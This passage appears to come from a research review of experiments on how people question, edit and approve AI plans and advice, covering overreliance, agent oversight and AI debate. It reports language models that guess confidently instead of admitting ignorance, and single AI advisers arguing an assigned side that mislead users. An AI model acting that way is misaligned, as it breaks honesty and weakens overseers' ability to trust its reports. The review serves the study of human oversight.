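Kayande and colleagues attribute this to differences in effort and guidance. Students who saw how much they could improve reported more effort but had no guidance on what to change. Corrective feedback gave that guidance, but students who received it reported less effort, perhaps because they relied on the software's suggestions instead of thinking for themselves. The published version of the study, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, concludes that the two kinds of feedback have little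 effect on lasting learning unless students receive both.

This may also explain why feedback failed in the factory. Knowing how little the factory would have cost to run under the rule is much like knowing the upside. Students could see from the rule's advice what to do, but not which of their ideas about the factory was wrong. A message such as "you are putting too much weight on this period's costs" might have helped more. Nobody has tried this in the factory, and the analogy with rating donors is loose, because that task has no equivalent of the understaffed factory.

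The charity experiment was small, with only 16 to 20 students in each group after the researchers excluded nine people whose first ratings followed no consistent pattern. A more important limit is that the software used the same weights the researchers had used to generate the donations. In a real company nobody knows the true weights, and managers who received corrective feedback from a bad model would learn its mistakes. For example, the marketer with the home-made "impression" formula would come to trust it more.

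Students who had learned more also rated the software higher. The difference in learning between the control group and the group with both kinds of feedback corresponds to about half a point on the five-point rating scale. Students rated the software after seeing their results, but how much money they had made had no detectable effect on their ratings. Similarly, the MARKSTRAT managers' and students' own results had no detectable effect on how useful they judged their tools to be. However, Kayande and colleagues didn't assign people to learn more or less, so students who liked the software may have paid more attention to it and so learned more.

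Kayande and colleagues wanted managers to stop underrating good software, the opposite of the problem Davis and Kottemann were trying to solve. They cite a success in the timber industry that Lembersky and Chi described in 1986. Foremen used a simulator to cut a sample of tree stems by their old instructions, then cut the same stems by new instructions from an optimiser. The system's sponsors also encouraged them to try any other cutting pattern they liked. The foremen readily adopted the new instructions.

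In this case what-if analysis helped persuade people to accept a recommendation. The foremen could compare their own method with the optimiser's on the same stem, and each stem was a separate problem, so a badly cut log didn't make the next recommendation expensive to follow. The account comes from people who wanted the system to succeed, and no comparison group of foremen received the instructions without the simulator. The case still suggests a better way to use the what-if tool in the factory. Students could have run their own plan and the rule's plan side by side over many periods before committing to either.

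### Designing for calibration

The green icons and the guided sequence improved decisions by steering people before they chose. The combined feedback in the charity experiment also improved decisions, by changing how people thought about donors. Feedback on the factory rule and the sorters' percentages changed opinions but not performance. The new opinions were more accurate in the factory, but may not have been in the post office.

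Users can even give lower ratings to software that improves their performance more. The Rotterdam School of Management describes two studies of software meant to make people more creative, one of which asked people to design a marketing campaign. Neither study found that users rated software significantly higher when it improved their performance more, and some of the correlations were significantly negative. A company that chose software based on users' opinions could therefore end up with the less effective system.

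Kasper argues in *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration* that a system needs expressiveness, visibility and inquirability to make its users well calibrated. Roughly, these concern how the system expresses a problem, how well it lets the user see the problem, and how the user can inquire into it. What-if analysis falls mainly under inquirability. Ashford and Kasper's laboratory test supported the theory but covered only expressiveness and visibility, so it provides little evidence about whether asking a model more questions makes people better calibrated.

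Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better decisions. A baker who is 90% sure of plans that work out 60% of the time can become perfectly calibrated by feeling 60% sure, but will earn no more if the plans stay the same. The lower confidence helps only if it leads the baker to look for a better plan or ask someone who knows the trade. In Kahai and colleagues' experiment, people with higher expectations were less inclined to think further, which makes that benefit plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

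The most direct remedy for overconfidence would be to show people how often they are right when they feel sure. A spreadsheet could prompt the baker each evening to estimate how likely the plan is to reach its target, and report after a few months that plans rated 90% had succeeded on 24 of 40 mornings. The students and mail sorters did not get this kind of feedback. The factory students learned how the rule would have done, the mail sorters how closely they had followed theirs, and the charity students where their weights were wrong.

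## What experiments with AI advice and AI plans show about interactive questioning

Each AI plan is new, so the person approving it often has no record of past plans to check their confidence against. They can still question the plan before accepting it. In experiments on this kind of questioning, "interactive" can mean three different activities.

Suppose an AI agent, software that plans a task and uses other programs to carry it out, proposes that the bakery run a market stall on Saturdays. The owner can change the expected number of customers and have the system recompute the profit, which is the kind of what-if analysis the earlier experiments tested. The owner can also ask in conversation why the stall needs two assistants. The reply may rest on a new calculation, or a language model may have produced a plausible answer without one. Finally, the owner can delete one assistant from the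 plan, perhaps without seeing how that changes the profit.

No published experiment seems to have had people ask what-if questions of the system that wrote a plan, see the recomputed results, and then accept or reject plans that are sometimes flawed. Existing experiments each cover part of this, and many measure overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice or a wrong plan.

### Editing an agent's plan

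Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor now have plan modes, in which the agent lists its steps before starting work. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates such a mode for spreadsheet agents, reports mixed earlier evidence on explicit planning stages. These stages can make a task clearer and easier to steer, but they add mental work, and people can misjudge plans that are plausible but wrong.

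In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 online participants use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Correcting actions | Editing the plan | Both |
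|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Editing helped with the currency exchanges, where the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction unless someone split the step, which few people did. Editing made results worse with the alarms, where people sometimes broke a plan that already worked. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan did not prevent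 that, but correcting the agent's choice sometimes did.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models agents use in 2026, so these success rates are out of date. If the plans were better, people editing them would have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. The flaw was easy to miss, since the plan mentioned both transactions and failed only because of the rule of one action per step.

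The paper's summary measure of trust is harder to interpret because it counts trust as correct only if the plan was flawless, whatever happened afterwards. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake, although it succeeded 78% of the time with no intervention, while trusting the Japan plan counted as correct, although it succeeded 6% of the time. By this measure, people were right about half the time whether or not they could edit. A second measure, which compared people's trust in the execution with the result, also showed no benefit from taking part.

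People who could edit the plans were significantly less confident in them than people with no involvement, and people who could correct the agent were less confident in the execution. The theory of active involvement predicts the opposite. Editing raised mental demand and frustration, which may have lowered confidence, or people may have taken the edit button as a sign that the plan needed editing. The editors also never saw a predicted result for the plan they had changed, so they lacked the simulated successes that the factory managers saw on their screens. Participants rated their confidence on a scale, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was better calibrated.

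### Imagining a change without computing it

Reviewers can also work through a what-if question themselves, without a model. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

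Before giving a final judgement, one group picked the most important step in the plan and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another group identified the assumptions behind at least one step. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

The what-if group accepted flawed work most often, and the assumptions group least often. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the group with no exercise. Questions about assumptions may therefore work better than what-if questions, but the experiment doesn't show that what-if questions cause overreliance.

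Even that result is less certain than it looks. The reported effect size implies that the test treated each person's three judgements of flawed work as independent, which overstates the evidence. The groups also ended up unequal in size, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the group with no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people in rotation and attributed the imbalance to dropouts. If the less patient people left the assumptions group, those who remained would look more careful.

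A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people, seems to contradict the main finding. It shows the assumptions group as the least accurate and the what-if group as the most accurate. But it also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, which is the reverse of the raw results. Both discrepancies would be explained if the analysis had accidentally modeled the chance of a wrong answer instead of a correct one. In that case, it would support the main finding and also show that the assumptions group was more accurate than the group with no exercise.

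The two exercises differed in the information they gave people as well as the kind of thinking they required. For the assumptions exercise, a language model had written a likely assumption behind each step, along with a wrong alternative. The what-if exercise used a fixed template and gave people nothing new to consider. The difference in results may therefore come from the extra information, as the gains from the MARKSTRAT tool seem to have done.

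According to the paper's abstract, people found the what-if exercise more helpful, which would be another case of people's opinions not matching the results. The detailed results are weaker than that, because ratings of the two exercises did not differ significantly. People rated the combination of the two highest, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise.

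### Asking a planner about conflicts

In other research, people ask a planner what-if questions. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that meets a set of goals. It can work out which goals conflict, so its answers come from exact calculation.

Suppose a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks what happens if dinner is compulsory, the answer is that the match must be dropped. If the match is worth 3 points to the parent, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points. The planner is given the conflicts but not the points, so it can't choose the best plan.

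*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes an early tool that lets users ask why a plan leaves out something they want. A small preliminary study of the tool had encouraging results. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues gave 131 people a much harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 15 minutes to find a good plan. About half chose from a fixed set of questions. The others could type questions in their own words, and a language model translated the questions for the planner and put the planner's answers into ordinary English.

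People with the chat averaged 20.8 points and people with the fixed questions averaged 20.5, while the best possible plan was worth 27. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 points lower with the chat to about 1.8 points higher, so the chat probably had little effect on the score. Yet people with the chat were significantly more likely to say that the explanations had helped them improve their plans and had made the task easier.

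That resembles the factory, where the tool's perceived value exceeded its measured value. But both groups could question the same planner, so the experiment tested only what conversation added to questioning. Fouilhé and colleagues included no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explaining goal conflicts was more effective than giving no explanation. That result favours questioning, at least when the answers are exact.

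In the chat group, people who asked more questions found better plans (the correlation was 0.33), but the other group showed no such relationship. Asking questions may help more in the chat because one typed question could trigger many queries to the planner. The correlation may also arise because people who try harder ask more questions and plan better.

Many people also need help thinking of questions. Participants in a pilot study often struggled to do this, so the researchers had the software suggest some. About 62% of the questions in the chat group came from these suggestions. A popular one was whether the plan had room for more goals, which is a good way to find an improvement. This fits Dos Santos and Bariff's finding that students did better when the system guided them through a model.

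The experiment measured how well people found a plan that suited given preferences. It did not include a bad plan for them to catch, and someone who is good at finding a suitable plan may still miss a false assumption in a finished proposal.

### Checking what an agent has done

Experiments on finished work are more relevant to catching errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web. Users can edit the agent's plan, review a record of its steps and take over the browser.

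In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the existing design, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 of a standard deviation.

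The clearer display raised people's confidence without clearly improving their accuracy, the same pattern seen with what-if analysis. With only 12 people, the estimates are rough, and the confidence result rests on the smaller number of cases in which someone missed an error. If the result holds up, a tool may make people overconfident even when it doesn't let them vary anything. In an intermediate study, people who had accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

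*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a related failure among 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their rate of finding the defects varied widely. Running many tests, like running many what-if scenarios, is weak evidence that someone has asked the right question.

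### Questioning a prediction

The closest AI equivalent of a what-if tool appears in an experiment on loans. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a tool for changing an applicant's details and getting a new prediction. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat in which they picked questions from menus. For one of these groups, the chat steered participants towards the features they had relied on in their own first decision. The last group could type freely to a language model.

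| Support | Correct decisions | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Menu chat with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Language model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with any of the explanation tools agreed with the AI more often, and they were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People using the language model chat did worst on this measure, significantly worse than those using the dashboard. They also took nearly three times as long as people with only the prediction and were right about as often.

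As in the factory, people took longer without a clear gain, although some of the extra time was compulsory because people in the menu chats had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant. Not all the extra reliance was a mistake, since following the AI every time would have given the right answer in 70% of cases, more than any group managed. The explanations made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice from the AI, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With a more accurate system, the same increase in agreement might have improved decisions.

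The researchers suggest that the tools created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. Some evidence supports this. People in the language model group were worst at naming the features that mattered most to the AI's prediction, yet they did not rate the explanations as significantly less useful or complete than other groups did. However, the researchers did not measure the illusion directly, and they added the language model group after preregistering the rest of the study.

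The experiment can't isolate the effect of what-if analysis either, because the dashboard gave users four other kinds of explanation. People may have trusted the system because they could change an applicant's income and watch the prediction flip, or a simple chart of the most important features may have been enough.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) describes large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, including cases unlike those the AI had learned from. Interactive explanations made people think the AI's help was more useful, but brought limited gains in performance and may have reinforced people's existing biases.

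### Explanations that people did not ask for

Explanations may affect reliance even when nobody can question them. In an experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers altered the data so that half the recommendations were wrong. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had most influenced the recommendation.

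Across both groups, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the system's advice an average of 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. On balance the advice made decisions worse, as expected from a system no more accurate than a coin toss.

The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who held these beliefs followed wrong advice more often. When the analysis controlled for the two beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can both help and harm.

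The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how transparent the AI seemed or how much people trusted it. The direct link between having an explanation and making harmful switches was weak (a correlation of 0.105) and not statistically significant with 200 people. The experiment therefore identifies a plausible way that explanations could lead to overreliance, but it doesn't establish that they made decisions worse.

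*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change in the inputs would alter a prediction. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. The effect of the ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Earlier studies had also produced conflicting results on whether counterfactual explanations raise trust.

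Explanations can also reduce overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an AI system that gave counter-explanations, which argue against its own advice, when a user's reported trust reached a threshold of 8 on a ten-point scale. This reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate in almost all the settings tested. Users didn't have to think of a good question, because the system supplied the opposing case when they were most likely to need it. A baker who chooses the questions might ask only about busy mornings and never see an argument for baking less.

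### The missing comparison with a good summary

An interactive tool usually gives people more information as well as more control. To learn whether the questioning itself helps, researchers would have to compare the tool with a good written summary of the same information, but the main experiments used other comparisons.

| Experiment | What people could do | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
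| He and colleagues, agent plans | Edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, or both | The same plan, with no way to change it |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Imagine a change to the plan, examine its assumptions, or both | The same plan and draft, with no exercise |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Question a planner in their own words | The same planner, with fixed questions |
| He and colleagues, loans | Change inputs and get other explanations, by dashboard or chat | The AI's prediction only |

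In the loan experiment, the comparison group received no explanation, so any extra reliance could come from the information, the interaction or both. In the plan-editing and writing experiments, everyone received the plan, but the comparison groups received no summary of its weak points. Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of asking questions. None of the four experiments included a written summary of the answers that good questions would have produced.

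The form of such a summary can greatly affect how well people handle wrong answers. In their intermediate study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people check finished answers with three kinds of summary. People correctly handled 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a text that linked to its sources, and 15 of 23 with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a what-if tool could perform much better than the flowchart but no better than the list of requirements and assumptions.

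A written summary can cover most of what matters about a loan application with 11 features, but a list of all 224 conflicts in the parent's afternoon would be useless to someone with 15 minutes to plan. Asking questions should have the greatest advantage over reading a summary in problems like the parent's, where the useful answer depends on which goals the person is willing to give up.

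## What the findings predict for people who approve AI-proposed plans

Predictions about people who question an AI planner before approving its plan are inferred from studies of other tasks, but they can still be specific enough to test. Suppose two groups of approvers review the same plans, some sound and some with a known flaw. One group can ask the planner what-if questions, while the other reads a good written summary of the same information.

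| Measure | Sceptical position | Favourable position, if the model fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans approved | As many as with the summary | Fewer than with the summary |
| Confidence as approvers ask more questions | Rises for sound and flawed plans alike | Rises for sound plans and falls for flawed ones |
| How useful approvers find the questioning | Useful, even when it did not help them | No firm prediction, since users of good tools have often missed the benefit |

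The sceptical position would be wrong about approvers if the questioners clearly approved fewer flawed plans than the readers, or if the questioners' confidence fell as they questioned flawed plans. Its separate claim about usefulness would be wrong if approvers who gained nothing from the questions could tell that they had gained nothing. The favourable position would be wrong if questioners approved flawed plans as often as readers did, even with an accurate model and practice using it.

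Settling this would take a large experiment. If readers approved 40% of flawed plans and questioners approved 30%, researchers would need about 360 verdicts on flawed plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person gave several verdicts.

The researchers would also have to establish how well the model fits before they saw the verdicts, because otherwise a defender could blame any failure on the model. They would need to set the number of questions themselves, since worried approvers probably ask more, which could make it look as if questions lower confidence. They would also have to count the sound plans that people rejected, because an approver who rejects everything catches every flaw. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for AI supervisors that watch other agents at work, penalises a supervisor both for letting an agent make an error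 and for interrupting an agent that was going to succeed.

### Another author and a different decision

The factory managers made their own plans, whereas an approver has put no work into the plan and has no pride in it. This should weaken any overconfidence that comes from active involvement. The approver also starts out knowing less about the plan than its author, and so can learn more from each question. Both differences favour questioning, but they shrink if the approver asks for changes. After three rounds of amendments to the market stall plan, the bakery's owner is partly its author. Solomon's participants followed a simulator's advice more readily once they had adjusted its settings.

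The decision is also easier in one respect, because an approver needs to find only one fatal flaw to reject a bad plan, while the managers had to search for a good one. Asking what happens if half as many customers come to the stall may be enough to reject the plan. In the factory, the managers would have had to follow such a question with many more trials.

On the other hand, small discoveries are less useful when the only decision is whether to approve a plan. A manager can respond to a minor finding by changing production by a few units, but an owner who learns that the stall would earn 5% less in light rain will usually approve it anyway. Many answers therefore can't improve the decision, though any of them may affect the owner's confidence in it, as the sceptics would expect.

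Approvers can also send a plan back, but the questions they have already asked then reveal less about the revised version. If the plan for the stall fails when the owner asks about rain, the planner can add an awning and resubmit it. Passing the rain question the second time is poor evidence that the rest of the plan is sound, because the planner may have fixed only what the owner asked about.

AI planners can also run their own what-if checks. In *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of failures in AI plans, researchers had GPT-5.4 work through structured what-if checks as it planned. The checks cut failures by an average of 1.48 per plan across 100 tasks. Latent failures, which do not show up immediately, fell by 0.58 per plan. Irreversible failures fell from 0.55 per plan to about 0.37, though that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

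This is good evidence that planners can improve their plans by asking what-if questions. The approver then has fewer flaws to find, but those left are the ones the planner's checks missed. An approver who repeats the same checks will probably learn little and may still feel reassured.

### Outcomes that approvers never see

The managers could see what their decisions had cost, but an approver who rejects a plan may never learn whether it would have worked, and one who approves it may have moved on before a hidden problem appears. The outcomes approvers do see can make their judgment look better than it is. If 80% of a planner's proposals are sound, someone who approves all of them will see about four in five succeed, and may credit their own careful questioning.

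Without feedback, people should be more likely to keep a mistaken belief in the tool. The effect may be modest, since few managers in the factory changed their minds even after a full comparison of their two rounds.

Software can supply some of the missing outcomes. *ReplayRCA* measures oversight by counterfactual replay, which reruns an agent's task with something changed to see whether the result differs. This works because the agents operate in a simulated back office, but nobody can rerun a real Saturday at the market. The spreadsheet agent in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* offers a more modest remedy by letting users run part of a plan and inspect the result before continuing. The bakery could do the same by trying the stall for one morning before hiring anyone.

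### Answers from the plan's author

The factory tool calculated every cost correctly, so wrong answers did not cause the managers' weak results. People who approve AI-proposed plans may face the same difficulties and also receive wrong answers.

The MARKSTRAT students seem to have benefited from the tool's predictions even though these were wrong by 23% on average. But the students had written their own plans, so the tool's errors were separate from theirs. When one system produces both the plan and the what-if answers, the same mistake can affect both. Suppose the system bases its plan on an incorrect figure of 2,000 visitors to the Saturday market. It will use the same figure to work out what happens if it rains, flour costs more or an assistant is ill, so none of its answers will expose the mistake, even if they are all reassuring.

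A language model may also guess when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. On this test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

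The 59% figure is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it guessed wrong on about 24 of the other 40 and held back on about 16. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in factual knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its rate is higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though the test may have changed between the two reports.

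This test covers factual recall. A system that answers a what-if question by recalculating the plan doesn't have to recall anything, and could be right every time. But the result does show that a leading model often answers when it would do better to admit ignorance. An approver can't tell from the tone of a fluent reply about the stall whether the system ran a calculation.

Questions about the planner's own reasons are harder to answer faithfully. The owner might ask what would have to change for the plan to need only one assistant. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models how to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. The models usually proposed a change that worked but was much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models typically proposed one too small to change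 the prediction. Similarly, the bakery owner might hear that one assistant is enough below 100 customers. The planner might actually switch to one assistant at 180, or still send two at 100.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on classifying short texts and film reviews. Each model proposed edits meant to change its own prediction. With each doubling in model size, the edits changed the prediction 12 percentage points more often. These models were smaller and older than those that write plans in late 2026, so current planners may be considerably more reliable.

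When the researchers told models to identify the key reasons for a prediction before editing the text, the edits matched human reasoning better but changed the prediction less often. An approver who judges edits by how sensible they look would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

### Questioning one adviser, or hearing two

Experiments have tested how people judge claims when the AI adviser answering their questions is also defending a position. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. In some sessions they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a side the researchers had assigned at random. In others, two AI advisers argued for opposite sides.

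With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session gained about twice as much confidence as they did after a debate. With two opposed advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

Confidence ratings given after questioning a single adviser were a poor guide to accuracy. Rahman and colleagues treated each rating as a probability and averaged the squared gap between it and the truth, so lower scores are better. Single-adviser sessions scored 0.335 and debates scored 0.231, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

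Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and unfamiliar scientific topics. Accuracy went from 51% to 49% among people who heard from one adviser, and from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate. However, the debate group started lower. The percentages also imply groups of about 80 and 92 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance.

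A planner should usually be less misleading than these advisers, because nobody has told it to defend a randomly chosen position. If most of its plans are sound, an approver who defers to it will also be right more often. But a planner that explains its plan will tend to explain why the plan works, and these experiments suggest that being able to question the planner does little to protect the approver when it is wrong.

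### What ten favourable answers are worth

Questions could raise confidence in a plan without helping anyone find its flaws. For example, suppose a plan is 80% likely to be sound. A sound plan gets a favourable answer to the owner's question 95% of the time, and a flawed plan 90% of the time.

A favourable answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises them to 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. If the owner gets ten favourable answers and treats them as independent, the odds seem to rise to 6.9 to 1, or 87%. But if the answers share one blind spot, such as the wrong number of visitors, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the probability is still 81%.

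A six-point gap would rarely matter, but with thirty questions the same mistake raises the owner's confidence to 95% when the evidence still supports only 81%. This happens whether the plan is sound or flawed, as the sceptical position predicts.

Now suppose the owner asks one better question: what would the stall earn with the number of visitors the market's organiser counted last year? A sound plan still passes 95% of the time, but a flawed plan passes only 30%. For every 100 plans, 80 of them sound, the two kinds of question compare as follows.

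| Question | Sound plans that pass | Flawed plans that pass | Chance the plan is sound after a pass | Chance the plan is sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans pass 90% of the time | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 81% | 67% |
| Flawed plans pass 30% of the time | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 93% | 22% |

One favourable answer to the better question justifies more confidence than ten favourable answers to weaker questions would, even if those ten were independent.

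The last column matters more for the decision. If approving a flawed plan loses as much as approving a sound one gains, the owner should approve any plan that is more than 50% likely to be sound. A plan that fails the weaker question is still 67% likely to be sound, so the owner should approve the plan whether it passes or fails, and asking that question alone cannot improve the decision. The owner should reject a plan that fails the better question.

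False answers make even a good question less useful. Suppose the planner gives a favourable answer half the time when the true answer is unfavourable. Flawed plans then pass the better question 65% of the time, and a pass justifies only 86% confidence that the plan is sound, down from 93%.

### How independent a second opinion is

Real answers probably fall between complete overlap and complete independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the overlap among ten forecasting agents that all ran on the same model. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Ten questions about one plan differ from ten forecasts of one event, so the 1.4 figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that ten answers from one planner are much closer to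 one piece of evidence than to ten.

Asking another company's model to check a plan may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation would appear between any two forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence, not subject to this problem, that models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

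In both debate experiments, the two opposing advisers were copies of one model. The improvement probably came from giving one copy the job of arguing the other side, since it can't have come from different models knowing different things. For an approver, asking a second system to make the best case for rejecting the plan may be more useful than asking it whether the plan looks sound. But this still won't reveal a wrong visitor count if neither system can check the count.

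### Practical consequences

Before asking any questions, an approver can write down what would justify rejecting the plan and give a first verdict. The owner might write that the stall must at least break even with 80 customers and must not take staff from the shop, then note that she is leaning towards approval. The case for this rests mainly on reasoning. Written criteria make it harder to explain away a bad answer, and a first verdict makes it possible to tell whether the questions changed the approver's mind.

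People in the loan experiment gave a first verdict, but those with explanation tools still abandoned correct answers more often, so a first verdict is not enough on its own. Ghosh and colleagues also had everyone rate the readiness of the AI's work before the exercises, so their experiment can't show whether giving a first rating helped. People who examined the plan's assumptions revised their ratings more often than people with no exercise, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. Nobody seems to have tested written rejection criteria for AI plans.

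Approvers should then choose questions whose answers could change their verdict. This principle follows from the arithmetic, and approvers can easily apply it by deciding, before they ask, what they will do if the answer is bad. If they would approve the plan anyway, the question can't improve the decision. The gains from guided exploration of a model give the principle some indirect support, but no experiment has trained approvers to pick questions this way.

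The best questions often bring in a fact from outside the planner, such as the organiser's count of visitors. It also helps to have the system recalculate the plan with the changed figure and show the inputs, because a description of what would happen may not match what the planner would do. Findings on models' explanations of their own predictions support this advice, though those findings come from classification tasks. Researchers have begun to build systems that check their own answers. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests one that checks the claims in a draft answer against evidence before replying. The test uses 41 questions about models that play a game, including 11 what-if questions.

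Approvers also need to know the plan well enough to notice an implausible answer, but the what-if chart in the bicycle experiment reduced students' awareness of their task. Reading the whole plan before opening the tool might limit this effect, but this is a guess.

The advice with the strongest evidence is that organisations choosing a tool should test approvers on plans with known flaws instead of asking them whether the tool helped. Nearly everyone in the 1991 experiment by Davis and colleagues believed the tool had helped, including those it had hurt. Users can also undervalue a tool that helps them, as did the students who chose customers for ABB. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* recommends showing users the likely results of each option, partly so that they recognise the value of a good system, but the same display could make a bad system look just as valuable.

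A company could mix plans with planted flaws into the normal flow, stop any that an approver lets through, and compare the results with and without the questioning tool. Including plans known to be sound would let it count needless rejections too. An approver who catches 14 of 20 planted flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so comparing tools across a whole team makes more sense than ranking its members. Planted flaws also cover only the problems somebody thought of. Real plans that failed after approval would make better test cases, provided the company keeps each plan as the approver saw it.
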